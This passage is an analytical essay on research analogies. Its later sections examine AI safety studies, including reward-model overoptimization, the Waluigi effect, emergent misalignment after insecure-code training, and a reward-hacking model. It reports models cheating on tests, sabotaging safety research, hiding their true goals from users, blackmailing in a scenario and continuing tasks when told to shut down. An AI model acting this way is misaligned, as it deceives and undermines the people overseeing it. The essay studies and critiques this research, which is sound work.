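Dunbar counted the analogies people used but didn't measure whether near ones gave better ideas. *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources* (Chan, Dow and Schunn, 2014) has data on this from OpenIDEO, a website where the public proposes solutions to social problems such as electronic waste. Contributors first post "inspirations", such as an existing recycling scheme or an observation about human nature. They then post short proposals, called concepts, and the site asks them to cite the inspirations they built on. A panel of designers and experts on the problem shortlists the most promising concepts.

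Across 12 problems, 707 concepts cited at least one inspiration, and the panel shortlisted 110 of those concepts (about 16%). Chan and colleagues measured the distance between each inspiration and its problem with a program that infers a text's topics from the words that occur together in it. An inspiration was near if its topics overlapped with those of the problem description, and far otherwise. For electronic waste, a near inspiration described an earlier effort to recycle electronics, and a far one described how people become attached to their possessions. Human judges who rated 199 inspirations agreed with the program about as well as they agreed with one another.

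The odds of reaching the shortlist were about a third lower for concepts whose sources were on average one standard deviation further from the problem. That would lower a 16% chance to about 11%, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 15%. The estimate adjusts for differences between authors and problems, the number of comments a concept received, and whether it built on other shortlisted concepts. The pattern hardly varied between the 12 problems. Concepts that relied on the most distant sources did about as well as concepts that cited no source.

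Chan and colleagues didn't assign sources at random, so people who chose far sources may have differed in other ways. The program also measured distance from the problem in general, and some of the far inspirations may have been useless for reasons unrelated to distance. The panel shortlisted proposals before anyone carried them out, and Si and colleagues found that such judgements can change a good deal afterwards. If unfamiliar ideas look riskier as proposals than they turn out to be, the panel would have underrated the proposals that drew on far sources.

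Earlier studies of distant sources disagree. Chan and colleagues list several experiments in which distant sources produced better or more novel ideas than near ones, and others in which they made no difference or did harm. Most of these experiments had a dozen or fewer people in each group and lasted an hour or less, which is little time to make use of a distant source. *The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation* (Chan and Schunn, 2014) tracked distant analogies and new concepts as they occurred in engineering design. Chan and colleagues count it, with Dunbar's work, among the observational studies that found no strong connection between the two.

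Both studies are evidence against the idea that a more distant source tends to give a better hypothesis. They don't rule out borrowing from history and literature, since some of the shortlisted concepts came from distant sources, and nobody in either study used a royal court or a play to think about software. Someone with a month to study mail assistants should probably look first at what goes wrong with other summaries, then read about regents if there is time left.

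An AI researcher who draws an analogy to regencies might also ask a historian about it. Chan and colleagues mention a fairly robust finding that people from outside a field often produce the most creative solutions to its problems. One possible explanation is that outsiders know their own field well enough to reject shallow comparisons to it. A historian of regencies would know how many regents handed over power on time, whereas an AI researcher who has read one good book about them probably wouldn't. Chan and colleagues say that hardly anyone has tested this explanation directly.

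### How a claim gained authority

A poor source wastes some time if it stays in the laboratory. To find out what happens to a weakly supported idea after publication, we have to follow it from paper to paper. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres.

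Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical database PubMed for every paper in English that might discuss the claim, and read 766 of them. Of these, 242 discussed β amyloid or the molecules it comes from in connection with the disease. He extracted every statement about the claim from each of the 242, along with the citations given to support it. He drew a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow to the paper it cites. He labelled each paper by whether it contained relevant data, and each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

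The network had 675 citations, of which 636 were supportive and only 21 critical. It also contained 220,553 supportive citation paths, chains in which one paper cites another, which may cite a third, and so on. The number is so large because paths multiply very easily. Ten papers that each cite all the earlier ones have only 45 citations among them but 1,013 paths, even if none of the ten contains any data.

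Ten papers in the network had the data most relevant to the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those four probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten, which Greenberg calls citation bias.

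Citation bias can occur without bad faith. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems recalls that for a year or two she left a contrary twin study out of her talks, even though she knew its findings well and had collaborated with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she was writing a review. Greenberg adds that many authors in his citation network may never have heard of the contrary data, because no review article mentioned them. The people who collected those data had little reason to keep bringing them up, since there is little more to say about a failure to find something.

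Greenberg uses the term "amplification" for the spread of a claim through papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive citation paths grew 777-fold. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of all the paths. A reader who followed the references would usually reach one of these reviews, whose own references led to the supportive data and away from the rest.

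To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who cited the supportive findings also cited the equivalent contrary ones. He measured each paper's authority with a standard method, similar to those search engines use to rank web pages. In the real network, the ten most authoritative papers all endorsed the claim. In the simulated one, five of the six contrary papers also gained authority. Greenberg concluded that the claim's authority had come from how people cited it. He didn't conclude that the claim was false, and he had done no experiments on muscle.

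### From "may" to a grant application

Papers in the network also presented hypotheses as facts. Many stated that β amyloid builds up early in the disease, before other things go wrong in the muscle. The order matters because only something that comes first could be the cause. Greenberg found 27 papers that made this claim, as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and supported it with 37 citations. Nine of those citations were to papers that didn't discuss the order of events.

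One chain of citations ended in a successful application for public research money. In a 1995 review, Askanas and Engel hypothesized that β amyloid builds up early. A later paper on animal or cell models of the disease cited the review and called the early build-up likely. The applicants then wrote that the build-up "is an early event", citing both papers, and said that this justified "our focused investigation" of β amyloid, although nobody in the chain had added a measurement of what happens first.

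The application shows why two references can provide less evidence than one. The later paper's support for the claim came from the review, which only proposed it as a hypothesis. A member of the funding panel who initially gives the claim a probability of 10% should therefore stay close to 10%. If she instead treats each reference as an independent result with a likelihood ratio of 3, she multiplies the odds by 9 and arrives at 50%.

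A similar change happened in a single citation elsewhere in the network. An early laboratory study reported that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. In 2006 Murphy and Golde cited that study when they stated, without qualification, that the deposits come before the muscle fibres develop holes.

A hypothesis that comes to be repeated as fact has changed in the same way as an analogy that was offered as a suggestion and later treated as support. This can happen even if each author is only slightly careless. If each author who repeats a claim has a 10% chance of dropping the "may", and nobody ever puts it back, the claim is more likely than not to be stated as fact after seven repetitions, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. If authors check the original often enough to halve the error rate, it takes 14 repetitions.

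Greenberg asked for 27 grant applications under the US Freedom of Information Act and received nine, all of which had won public funding. Eight of the nine contained biased citations or invented facts of this sort. He points out that funders look for a strong hypothesis based on the current literature, which rewards applicants for repeating what that literature says.

### Whether the same could happen in AI safety

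Using Greenberg's network as a warning to AI safety researchers is itself an argument by analogy, and it has to meet the same conditions as the argument about regents. His study shows that citation can turn a hypothesis into an accepted fact in a field with professional journals. We can't infer from it how often this happens, since he studied one claim, which he chose partly because so many people accepted it. Greenberg thinks many claims that spread by repetition rest on sound data.

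The causes he identified may still have counterparts in AI safety. In the network he studied, authors often cited reviews instead of data, a few groups wrote the reviews that everyone read, nobody repeated contrary findings, and a confident hypothesis helped with funding. Any small research field could have all of these features, and nothing about AI safety obviously prevents them.

AI safety researchers publish much of their work as forum posts and preprints, which appear before peer review or without it. This difference from the medical literature Greenberg studied may matter less than it seems, because peer review is normal there and didn't prevent the citation distortions he found. Authors did sometimes get around peer review by citing conference abstracts as if they were full papers. Greenberg found 17 such citations, to 12 different abstracts. A forum post can gain standing in much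 the same way, because a post about regents looks like a careful experiment in a list of references.

Forum posts also have an advantage over journal articles. They usually link directly to their sources, and a reader who finds that a link doesn't support the claim can say so in the comments, where later readers will see it. But people on forums often repeat an idea without citing anyone. When a claim spreads this way, a citation study like Greenberg's can't trace it, and readers have no links to follow to find out whether it began as a comparison.

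For claims about future AI systems, the biggest difference is in the data. The muscle researchers ignored contrary data that a conscientious reader could have found in the six papers. If nobody can yet observe the AI systems in question, there may be no primary data on either side. In that case, every citation is amplification in Greenberg's sense, and citation bias in his sense can't occur until someone has done a relevant study that others could neglect. Until then, the number of people repeating the claim may be the only sign of support readers can see.

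A researcher could check for this by collecting every post, preprint and article that makes a particular claim, for example that "systems that control information tend to acquire power". She would record whether each author presents it as a comparison, a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and follow the citations to see whether they lead to an observation. This would be tedious, as it was for Greenberg. *Micropublications* proposes a format that would make it easier, in which authors cite the specific claim they rely on instead of a whole paper, so that software can trace the claim back to its data.

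### Forty-three works on nuclear history

AI governance, the study of how governments and other institutions should control AI, has a substantial literature on historical comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz searched two databases of academic publications, a preprint server and the web for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" combined with "artificial intelligence". She then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the reference lists of the works she selected for further works.

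Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough detail, and works that made no recommendations. These exclusions were sensible for a review of lessons, but they removed works that mention the bomb in passing, where a slip would be easiest, and some works by critics who think the comparison is a mistake. Because the remaining works all drew lessons from nuclear history, reading them together will naturally give the impression that it has lessons to offer.

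She sorted the works into four problem areas. Those on the early development of a powerful technology cover the years around the first atomic bomb, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret. Works on international security use ideas about deterrence and arms races. Those on international institutions often discuss whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes safe nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. Works on domestic regulation draw on the rules for nuclear power stations, including who pays after an accident.

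Many critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the analogy to help. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies build most of it, and inspectors can't detect it the way they can detect uranium. Hatz replies that authors use the analogy in several ways that don't require close similarity. It gives them concepts for describing competition between states, provides cautionary lessons, and widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. She accepts that these uses benefit from some minimal similarity.

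### Whether these uses still make claims about AI

Her finding would help the defenders of loose analogies if these three uses involved no factual claims about AI, because there would then be no claims to support. But each use can do without such claims only up to a point.

| Use of nuclear history | Makes no claim about AI | Makes a claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual language | Defines an arms race and a wider technology race | Fear of sabotage would deter states from racing to build superintelligence |
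| Cautionary lesson | The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control | Rivals will reject an AI treaty that preserves one country's lead |
| Wider policy options | Governments once seriously discussed giving up a powerful weapon | Advanced AI will make such proposals politically possible again |

Hatz's case for conceptual language holds for definitions. The term "arms race", for example, has helped scholars explain why competition over AI as a whole isn't one, since AI has many uses besides weapons. But she also cites a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction. States would hold back from trying to dominate through superintelligence because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. This would work only if rivals could notice such an attempt in time and do enough damage to stop it. The success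 of nuclear deterrence doesn't establish that they could, because that depends on facts about data centres and governments.

Cautionary lessons make the strongest claims of the three. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would see a similar AI proposal in the same way. This conclusion uses a single case to predict how future governments will react, and a prediction of failure needs as much support as a prediction of success. Hatz also reviews Ord's argument that, because Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory with equally strict security.

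Hatz rightly adds that people can also learn from a difference. For example, they may find that the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods won't work for AI because inspectors can't track software as they track uranium. This conclusion requires that software be hard to track and that inspection depend on tracking it, but not that the two technologies be similar. An expert on computer security could establish both points without knowing nuclear history, though she might not have thought of the question without the comparison.

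Using an analogy to widen policy options can come closest to making no claim. The Baruch Plan refutes the idea that no government would ever consider handing a decisive technology to an international body, and adding an option to a list doesn't imply that it would work. Hatz writes, however, that the historical precedents legitimise radical proposals for AI. A reader who takes a proposal more seriously because statesmen once discussed something like it has raised her estimate of its chances, but the Baruch Plan is an odd reason to do so, since it failed.

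Hatz is right that an analogy doesn't have to be close overall, but for most of these uses it has to hold in the respect that matters. Every work in her review makes recommendations, and every recommendation relies on some claim about what AI systems, companies or governments will do. A work may have separate evidence for that claim. If it doesn't, the claim rests on the nuclear case, whatever purpose the analogy was meant to serve.

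Hatz classified how the authors themselves used the analogy. She didn't measure slips, which would require checking whether later works that cite these 43 present a lesson as established fact when the original author drew it with caution. Many of the originals contain cautions that could get lost this way. Ord notes that no one can observe what would have happened had history gone differently, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that they have only one case.

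## AI safety cases in which a borrowed idea met a test

Most of the works Hatz reviewed draw lessons about treaties, secrecy and regulation, and researchers can't repeat those events to test the lessons. Other borrowed ideas in AI safety concern how a trained model behaves, which researchers can test directly. In four such cases, we can work out whether the comparison or the result came first, and whether the result would still hold if the comparison were false. The ideas come from British monetary policy, the conventions of fiction, a Shakespearean villain and attempts to teach apes language.

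### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, British officials tried to manage the money supply by relying on how money, incomes and interest rates had moved together in the past. The relationship soon broke down. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control. Most people know a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a paper on training language models, attributes that wording to Goodhart, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) credits it to Hoskin in 1996 and traces only the key ideas to Goodhart and a 1969 paper by Campbell.

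Goodhart's law is relevant to language models because developers often train them on a measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The score is a proxy for what people want, and the law suggests that it will become a worse proxy the more developers optimize the language model for it.

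Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in the 2022 paper by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could compare the proxy's score with the "true" one at every stage. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose like √K and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started.

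A simple curve with this shape is R = αd − βd², where R is the gold score, d is √K, and α and β are positive constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, R peaks at 2.5 when K is 25 and falls back to zero when K is 100. A developer who watched only the proxy would think the model was improving throughout.

A mild form of Goodhart's law doesn't predict this fall in the gold score. Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of the lead of the highest-scoring answer out of thousands will come from error. The score therefore overstates that answer's quality, but choosing more strictly still gives better answers. The gold score falls only if the answers that the proxy scores highest are worse than answers it scores lower. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* calls this "overoptimization" and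 treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law. Researchers had to measure whether it happens, and at what point.

Goodhart's law came decades before the experiment, but it may not have been what drew attention to the problem. AI researchers mainly got a memorable name from it. The same 2026 paper traces the worry about badly specified objectives to the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about it in 1960, fifteen years before Goodhart.

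The result would stand even if Goodhart had been wrong about British money. The causes in the two cases seem to differ. Banks and borrowers can change their behaviour when a government changes its policy, whereas the gold reward model stayed fixed and training found answers that the proxy scored too highly. Researchers use the law as a general statement about imperfect measures, so this difference is not the critical disanalogy it would be if they had offered the 1970s as evidence about reward models. Gao and his co-authors even apply the law to overfitting, in which a model does well on a finite sample and worse on new cases. They tested the general claim without relying on the British case, as eliminativists recommend.

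One obvious weakness of the experiment was that its "true" scores also came from a model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this limits any conclusion about deployed systems. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds that later researchers found a similar rise and fall with training methods that use no separate reward model.

In November 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported an experiment in which it trained a model on programming tasks. The model could score highly on some of them without doing all the work, but this was easier to check directly because a person can read a program to see whether it does its job. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, described the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The model learned to cheat, as Goodhart's law would suggest. It also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. Goodhart's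 law gives no reason to expect this, and an internet joke from 2023 came closer to predicting it.

### The Waluigi effect

In February 2023, users of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot posted conversations in which it turned rude or hostile. According to Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect*, a Twitter user called repligate reacted on 20 February with "Waluigi Effect!!" (Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of Luigi, Mario's brother in Nintendo's games.) On 2 March, Cleo Nardo turned the joke into a theory in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the forum LessWrong. Nardo claimed that training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite.

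Nardo starts from the view that a language model simulates whatever might have produced the text so far. Given a conversation, it continues as a mixture of all the characters who could plausibly be speaking. If a novel opened with Alice telling Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agreeing a little too eagerly, readers would suspect that Bob secretly loves them. A model trained on novels should make the same inference. Stories also tend to give a hero an opposite, so a reader who has met the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can partly predict Cruella de Vil. Outside fiction, a forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants is probably one where people discuss them.

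Nardo also argues from description length. Defining traits such as politeness and honesty takes a lot of information, but specifying whether a character has each trait or its opposite takes very little. So once training has specified a polite and honest assistant, specifying a rude and dishonest one takes little extra information.

Nardo's use of fiction is better than citing *Terminator*, because developers train language models on novels, whose conventions could affect how a model behaves. Nardo therefore proposed a possible cause within the models, and other people could test whether it has that effect.

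Nardo also conjectured that a long conversation will end with the bad character in charge, because a rude character can pretend to be polite, but a single rude answer rules out the polite character for good. One commenter objected with an example. Suppose Luigi always outputs A, Waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the model starts out giving each character 50%. Each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after ten the odds are 1,024 to 1. Even in an endless conversation, the total chance of seeing a B is only 50%.

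Another commenter replied that a model can use only a limited amount of text. If it uses just the last ten outputs, the probability of Waluigi never drops below 1/1,025, and a B always has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of coming next, so one will eventually appear. If the first ten outputs contain no B, it takes about 1,400 more before a B is more likely than not to have appeared. Nardo conceded that the switch wasn't inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

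The evidence was weaker than the argument. Nardo cited the Bing conversations, in which the chatbot turned rude and never turned polite again, but the name had started as a reaction to Bing, so those conversations couldn't independently test the theory. One commenter suspected that people had selected examples in which the chatbot switched quickly. Another asked how training with human feedback could strengthen hidden bad characters that never affected an answer during training. Nardo had concluded that such training is "irreparably inadequate" for making AI safe, and that the theory, itself inspired by story conventions, had "increased my credence in the absurd science-fiction tropes" that other researchers rejected. The second commenter thought these conclusions were far too strong for the evidence.

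*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply from September 2023, narrows the conjecture. It argues that training for a desirable property shouldn't make the opposite easier to get if both are simple and already present in the training text. LessWrong's reference page, *Waluigi Effect*, says the effect has "real-world examples" and that these include most jailbreaks, the prompts people use to make a chatbot break its rules. But a jailbreak only shows that someone can get a model to break a rule. The conjecture is that this is easier after the training than before it, so testing it requires trying the same prompts on both versions of the model.

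### Models trained to write insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published experiments that sound much like the Waluigi effect. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and sometimes suggested something dangerous when told that the user was bored. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

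Evans, the senior author, discussed the figures on AXRP (2025), an AI safety podcast. The model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time on questions the team had registered in advance, and 20% on a smaller set selected because bad answers were common there. The original model gave practically none in thousands of attempts. At first Evans suspected that the extra training had broken the model and made it answer at random, so the team trained other versions for comparison. A version trained on nearly the same requests, but with secure code in reply, gave misaligned answers only 1 or 2% of the time. Training another version on requests for insecure code, for example for a computer security class, mostly removed the effect, even though the code still had security flaws.

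The team didn't get the idea from the Waluigi effect. Evans told AXRP that they had found their result "in a way by accident", with no theory that led them to look for it. They had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and noticed that a model trained on insecure code gave itself a low score for alignment. Betley wondered whether the score was accurate and started asking the model open-ended questions. Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theoretical argument that had predicted the result, and that people in a small survey hadn't expected it. The team may well have known the general idea that language models imitate characters, which was popular among AI safety researchers, but Evans's account suggests they didn't use it to design the experiment.

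The conjecture and the experiments agree less closely than they first appear to, which weakens any argument that Nardo predicted the finding and nobody noticed.

| | Waluigi conjecture | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Towards a good character | On one narrow kind of bad behaviour |
| Result | The opposite character becomes easier to get | Bad answers appear on unrelated subjects |
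| Is earlier training in good behaviour needed? | Yes, the good character comes first | Apparently not |
| How complete is the change? | An exact opposite | Broad but uneven |

The third row of the table damages the comparison most. On Nardo's account, developers make the villain easy to reach by specifying the hero. But Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the experiments, that the effect also appears in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences. A defender could reply that these models have already been trained on plenty of text about helpful assistants, which is enough to specify the hero. That may be right, but it makes the conjecture harder to refute, because every language model has been trained on such text.

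The change is also less consistent than a full reversal would be. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe misalignment that varies a good deal from question to question. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful, which the exact opposite of a harmless assistant presumably wouldn't do. According to Evans, the same model may answer the dinner question with Nazis on one occasion and with Gandhi and Martin Luther King on another. This difference between occasions doesn't test Nardo's claim that the bad character stays once it has appeared, because that claim was about a single conversation.

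The argument about description length does better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a character has 20 traits, each of which takes 50 bits to describe and one more bit to mark as present or reversed. The whole character takes 1,020 bits. An instruction to reverse every trait can take as little as one extra bit. Specifying an assistant that is good except when a beginner asks for Python code takes more, because the exception must be described. On this view, making an assistant bad in every way is a simpler change than giving it one unusual vice. Evans similarly suggests that during training the model shifts to a generally bad assistant because, given everything the model has read, such an assistant is more probable than one that is ethical about everything except code.

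So Nardo had published part of a plausible explanation two years early, though it isn't settled whether that explanation is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits the idea that the training draws on something already in the model, but it doesn't show that it draws on a character from fiction. Nature Asia, summarising the version that appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, says it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads.

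The conjecture deserves only a little credit for fitting the result, because it could probably have accommodated the opposite one. If the model had stayed polite on every subject except code, a supporter could have said that training on code left the polite character unchanged. Nardo's post came before the result, but someone also needed to derive a definite prediction before seeing the result, and as far as Evans knows, nobody did.

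The experiments don't depend on the conjecture. Even if story conventions had no effect on language models, a model trained on insecure code would still give worse answers than one trained on secure code. Later researchers also found the effect when they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They would have had the same reasons to try these if nobody had proposed the Waluigi idea.

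### Edmund and the model that cheated

Anthropic compares the model in its November 2025 experiment with Edmund in *King Lear*. Edmund, an earl's illegitimate son, complains that people call him base, then forges a letter to turn his father against his brother and betrays nearly everyone else. Anthropic uses the comparison to suggest that someone who is called bad for one thing may come to behave badly in general, and that something similar can happen to a model that learns to cheat.

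The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, a form of cheating known as reward hacking, and then trained it in real programming environments. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the model developed many other bad behaviours as it learned to reward hack. When the researchers had it help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. In some cases, when asked about its goals, it first wrote that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that it should tell people something else because they wouldn't like this. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful assistant.

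The play appears to have been an illustration. Evans says that Anthropic's researchers started from his team's paper on insecure code, which came out nine months before Anthropic's, and tried to make the set-up much closer to how they actually train models. That is enough to explain the experiment's origin. Someone on the team may have had Edmund in mind all along, since people are poor at remembering how they got their ideas, but removing him from Anthropic's account would not change the evidence for the results.

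Edmund would make poor evidence in any case, because the play fits at least two explanations of his behavior. He resents the label, but he also wants his brother's land and says so. When he first complains about the word "base", he is already holding the forged letter. Shakespeare doesn't tell us whether Edmund would have behaved better if people had been kinder about his birth.

Anthropic's researchers tested the idea from Shakespeare by changing the model's training instructions to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere. According to The Decoder's headline, strict instructions not to cheat made the model more likely to sabotage and lie. So the wider misbehaviour depended on both how often the model cheated and how the instructions described the cheating.

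This fits the interpretation that the label matters, but there is a more mundane explanation. A model rewarded for cheating learns to disobey if its instructions forbid cheating, but not if they allow it. That disobedience would then spread to other tasks, regardless of whether the cheating makes the assistant a "bad" character. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by varying the permission and the moral label independently, for instance by asking for the cheating while calling it wrong, or by forbidding it without implying that it is wrong.

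Another observation counts somewhat against the disobedience explanation. For internal testing, AI companies keep "helpful-only" models trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Evans says that some of Anthropic's turned out to be partly misaligned, though nobody had intended this. These models had learned to obey, yet they still seem to have picked up bad tendencies of their own. Evans thinks that training a model to help with all kinds of bad activities probably gives it a somewhat bad disposition in general. His suggestion is closer to the Edmund story, but Anthropic didn't build these models to test it.

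The idea of changing the description while keeping the behaviour also has a source outside *King Lear*. Betley's team had already found that insecure code did much less damage when the user had asked for it. In both experiments, the model produces much the same bad output, and only the surrounding words make it innocent or not. Anyone who had read the first paper had good reason to try the second test.

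Anthropic's researchers already had their result when they wrote about it, so that result could not have proved their comparison with Edmund wrong. If the cheating had stayed within the programming tasks, they could have left Shakespeare out or used Autolycus from *The Winter's Tale*, a pickpocket who doesn't go on to commit treason. Goodhart's law could have failed its test, because Gao and his co-authors might have found that the gold score kept climbing. A reader who wants to know whether a comparison has had any predictive success should therefore look for a record of it from before the result. An illustration added afterwards isn't dishonest, and it can still suggest the next experiment. Thinking about Edmund might lead a researcher to ask whether a model that has already turned bad improves when someone stops treating it as bad. The experiment with insecure code gives her no particular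 reason to ask that.

### Lessons from a chimp

The last comparison is about researchers rather than models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI scheming with the attempt to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a system's developers don't want it to have. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and say they criticise the studies because they take the danger seriously.

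The ape research started well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned more than a thousand. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day act as an interpreter in the African jungle. Terrace also recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers and tallied what happened. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that a simpler hypothesis could explain much of the signing. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence repeats one request for an orange. Terrace published his negative results in 1979, and the funding disappeared.

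Summerfield and colleagues use this history to list things that can go wrong. Readers can check a study of AI for each one without knowing anything about apes.

| What went wrong with the apes | Question for an AI study | An example from Summerfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers wrote down the most impressive signs | How often did the behaviour occur, and after what prompts? | In the story that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit, a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing |
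| Nobody ruled out cues from the trainers | Would a model that isn't scheming do the same? | A study of models that hide their abilities had instructed them to give wrong answers |
| Nobody said what would count as language | What would count as scheming, and what wouldn't? | A model blackmailed an employee in a story that closed off other ways to reach its goal |
| Trainers saw their apes as almost human | Would a plainer description fit the result? | Models could tell test conversations from real ones, and researchers said that they "know" when they are being tested |

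The paper's real evidence is the examples in its table, which would be just as good if the chimpanzee Washoe had learned to use language fluently. In the study of hidden abilities, for instance, the model scored worse when its instructions told it to. Any model that follows instructions would be expected to do this, so the result can't show that models hide their abilities for reasons of their own. A reader can confirm this from the study's design.

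In several studies, a model gets two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of maths problems and to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on with the maths. Summerfield and colleagues propose a similar experiment in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers as often as in the shutdown experiment, a conflict alone could explain the shutdown result.

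The paper also found good work. An OpenAI o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, which the paper accepts is cheating. The figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was only 8%, and the chess study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. The paper praises an earlier Anthropic experiment for its control condition, in which the model learned either that its conversations would be used to retrain it or that they wouldn't. It also praises the insecure code experiments for carefully testing how far the effect spread.

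A reader can apply the checklist to the paper itself without having an opinion about Koko. Summerfield and colleagues criticize the field for relying on anecdotes, but they mostly illustrate each fault with examples and write "many" or "often" instead of reporting how many of the studies have it. They also contradict themselves about a result from research in which models were given hints about the right answers. In one place they say that the models mentioned using the hint in 20 to 30% of cases, and in another that the models failed to mention it 20 to 30% of the time. The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a model's written reasoning.

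"Lessons from a Chimp" relies more heavily on the history of ape-language research when it suggests that researchers studying AI scheming are biased. It says that most of the scheming papers come from a small group of people who know one another and already believe that very powerful AI is near, and that the apes' trainers had strong motives too. But it doesn't measure bias in either group, and plenty of researchers with strong motives turn out to be right. In the 1960s, critics complained that Karl von Frisch's experiments on honeybee dances lacked proper controls, and later experiments with better controls supported him. The collapse of ape-language research is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often such fields collapse.

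One objection that Summerfield and colleagues anticipate is that a chimpanzee's abilities stay roughly the same while AI improves every few months. They reply, "Granted – the comparison breaks down here!" They accept that a study could be useless by the time it appears if researchers wait for every possible control, though they think researchers had prioritised speed too much. This difference between chimpanzees and AI affects their advice about when to publish, but not the criticism of the study that told models to give wrong answers.

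Another objection is that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that people should assess evidence impartially whatever the stakes. They are right about what to believe, but the objection is partly about what to do. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100, it is worth taking at any probability above 1%. A developer who thinks the probability is only 2% can say so openly and still take the precaution, without treating an anecdote as an experiment.

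They are less convincing when they say that harmful behaviour is considerably less worrying if the model was only following instructions, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. People often give careless instructions. A manager who tells an assistant to hit a target at all costs may not mean it, and if the assistant then disables a safety check, learning that it was obedient won't help her much. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, since clearer instructions would help only with an obedient model.

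Their verdict also covers only work published by July 2025. Anthropic's reward hacking study came out four months later, and their questions apply to it quite well. Its controls were better than those in many of the earlier studies, because the researchers varied how they described the cheating to the model and saw the outcome change. Nobody had told the model to sabotage safety research, although the researchers had given it hints about cheating and put it in settings where cheating was rewarded. The study was weaker at describing behavior plainly, at least when it compared the model to Edmund in *King Lear*. Edmund resents how people treat him, and the experiment did not measure resentment.

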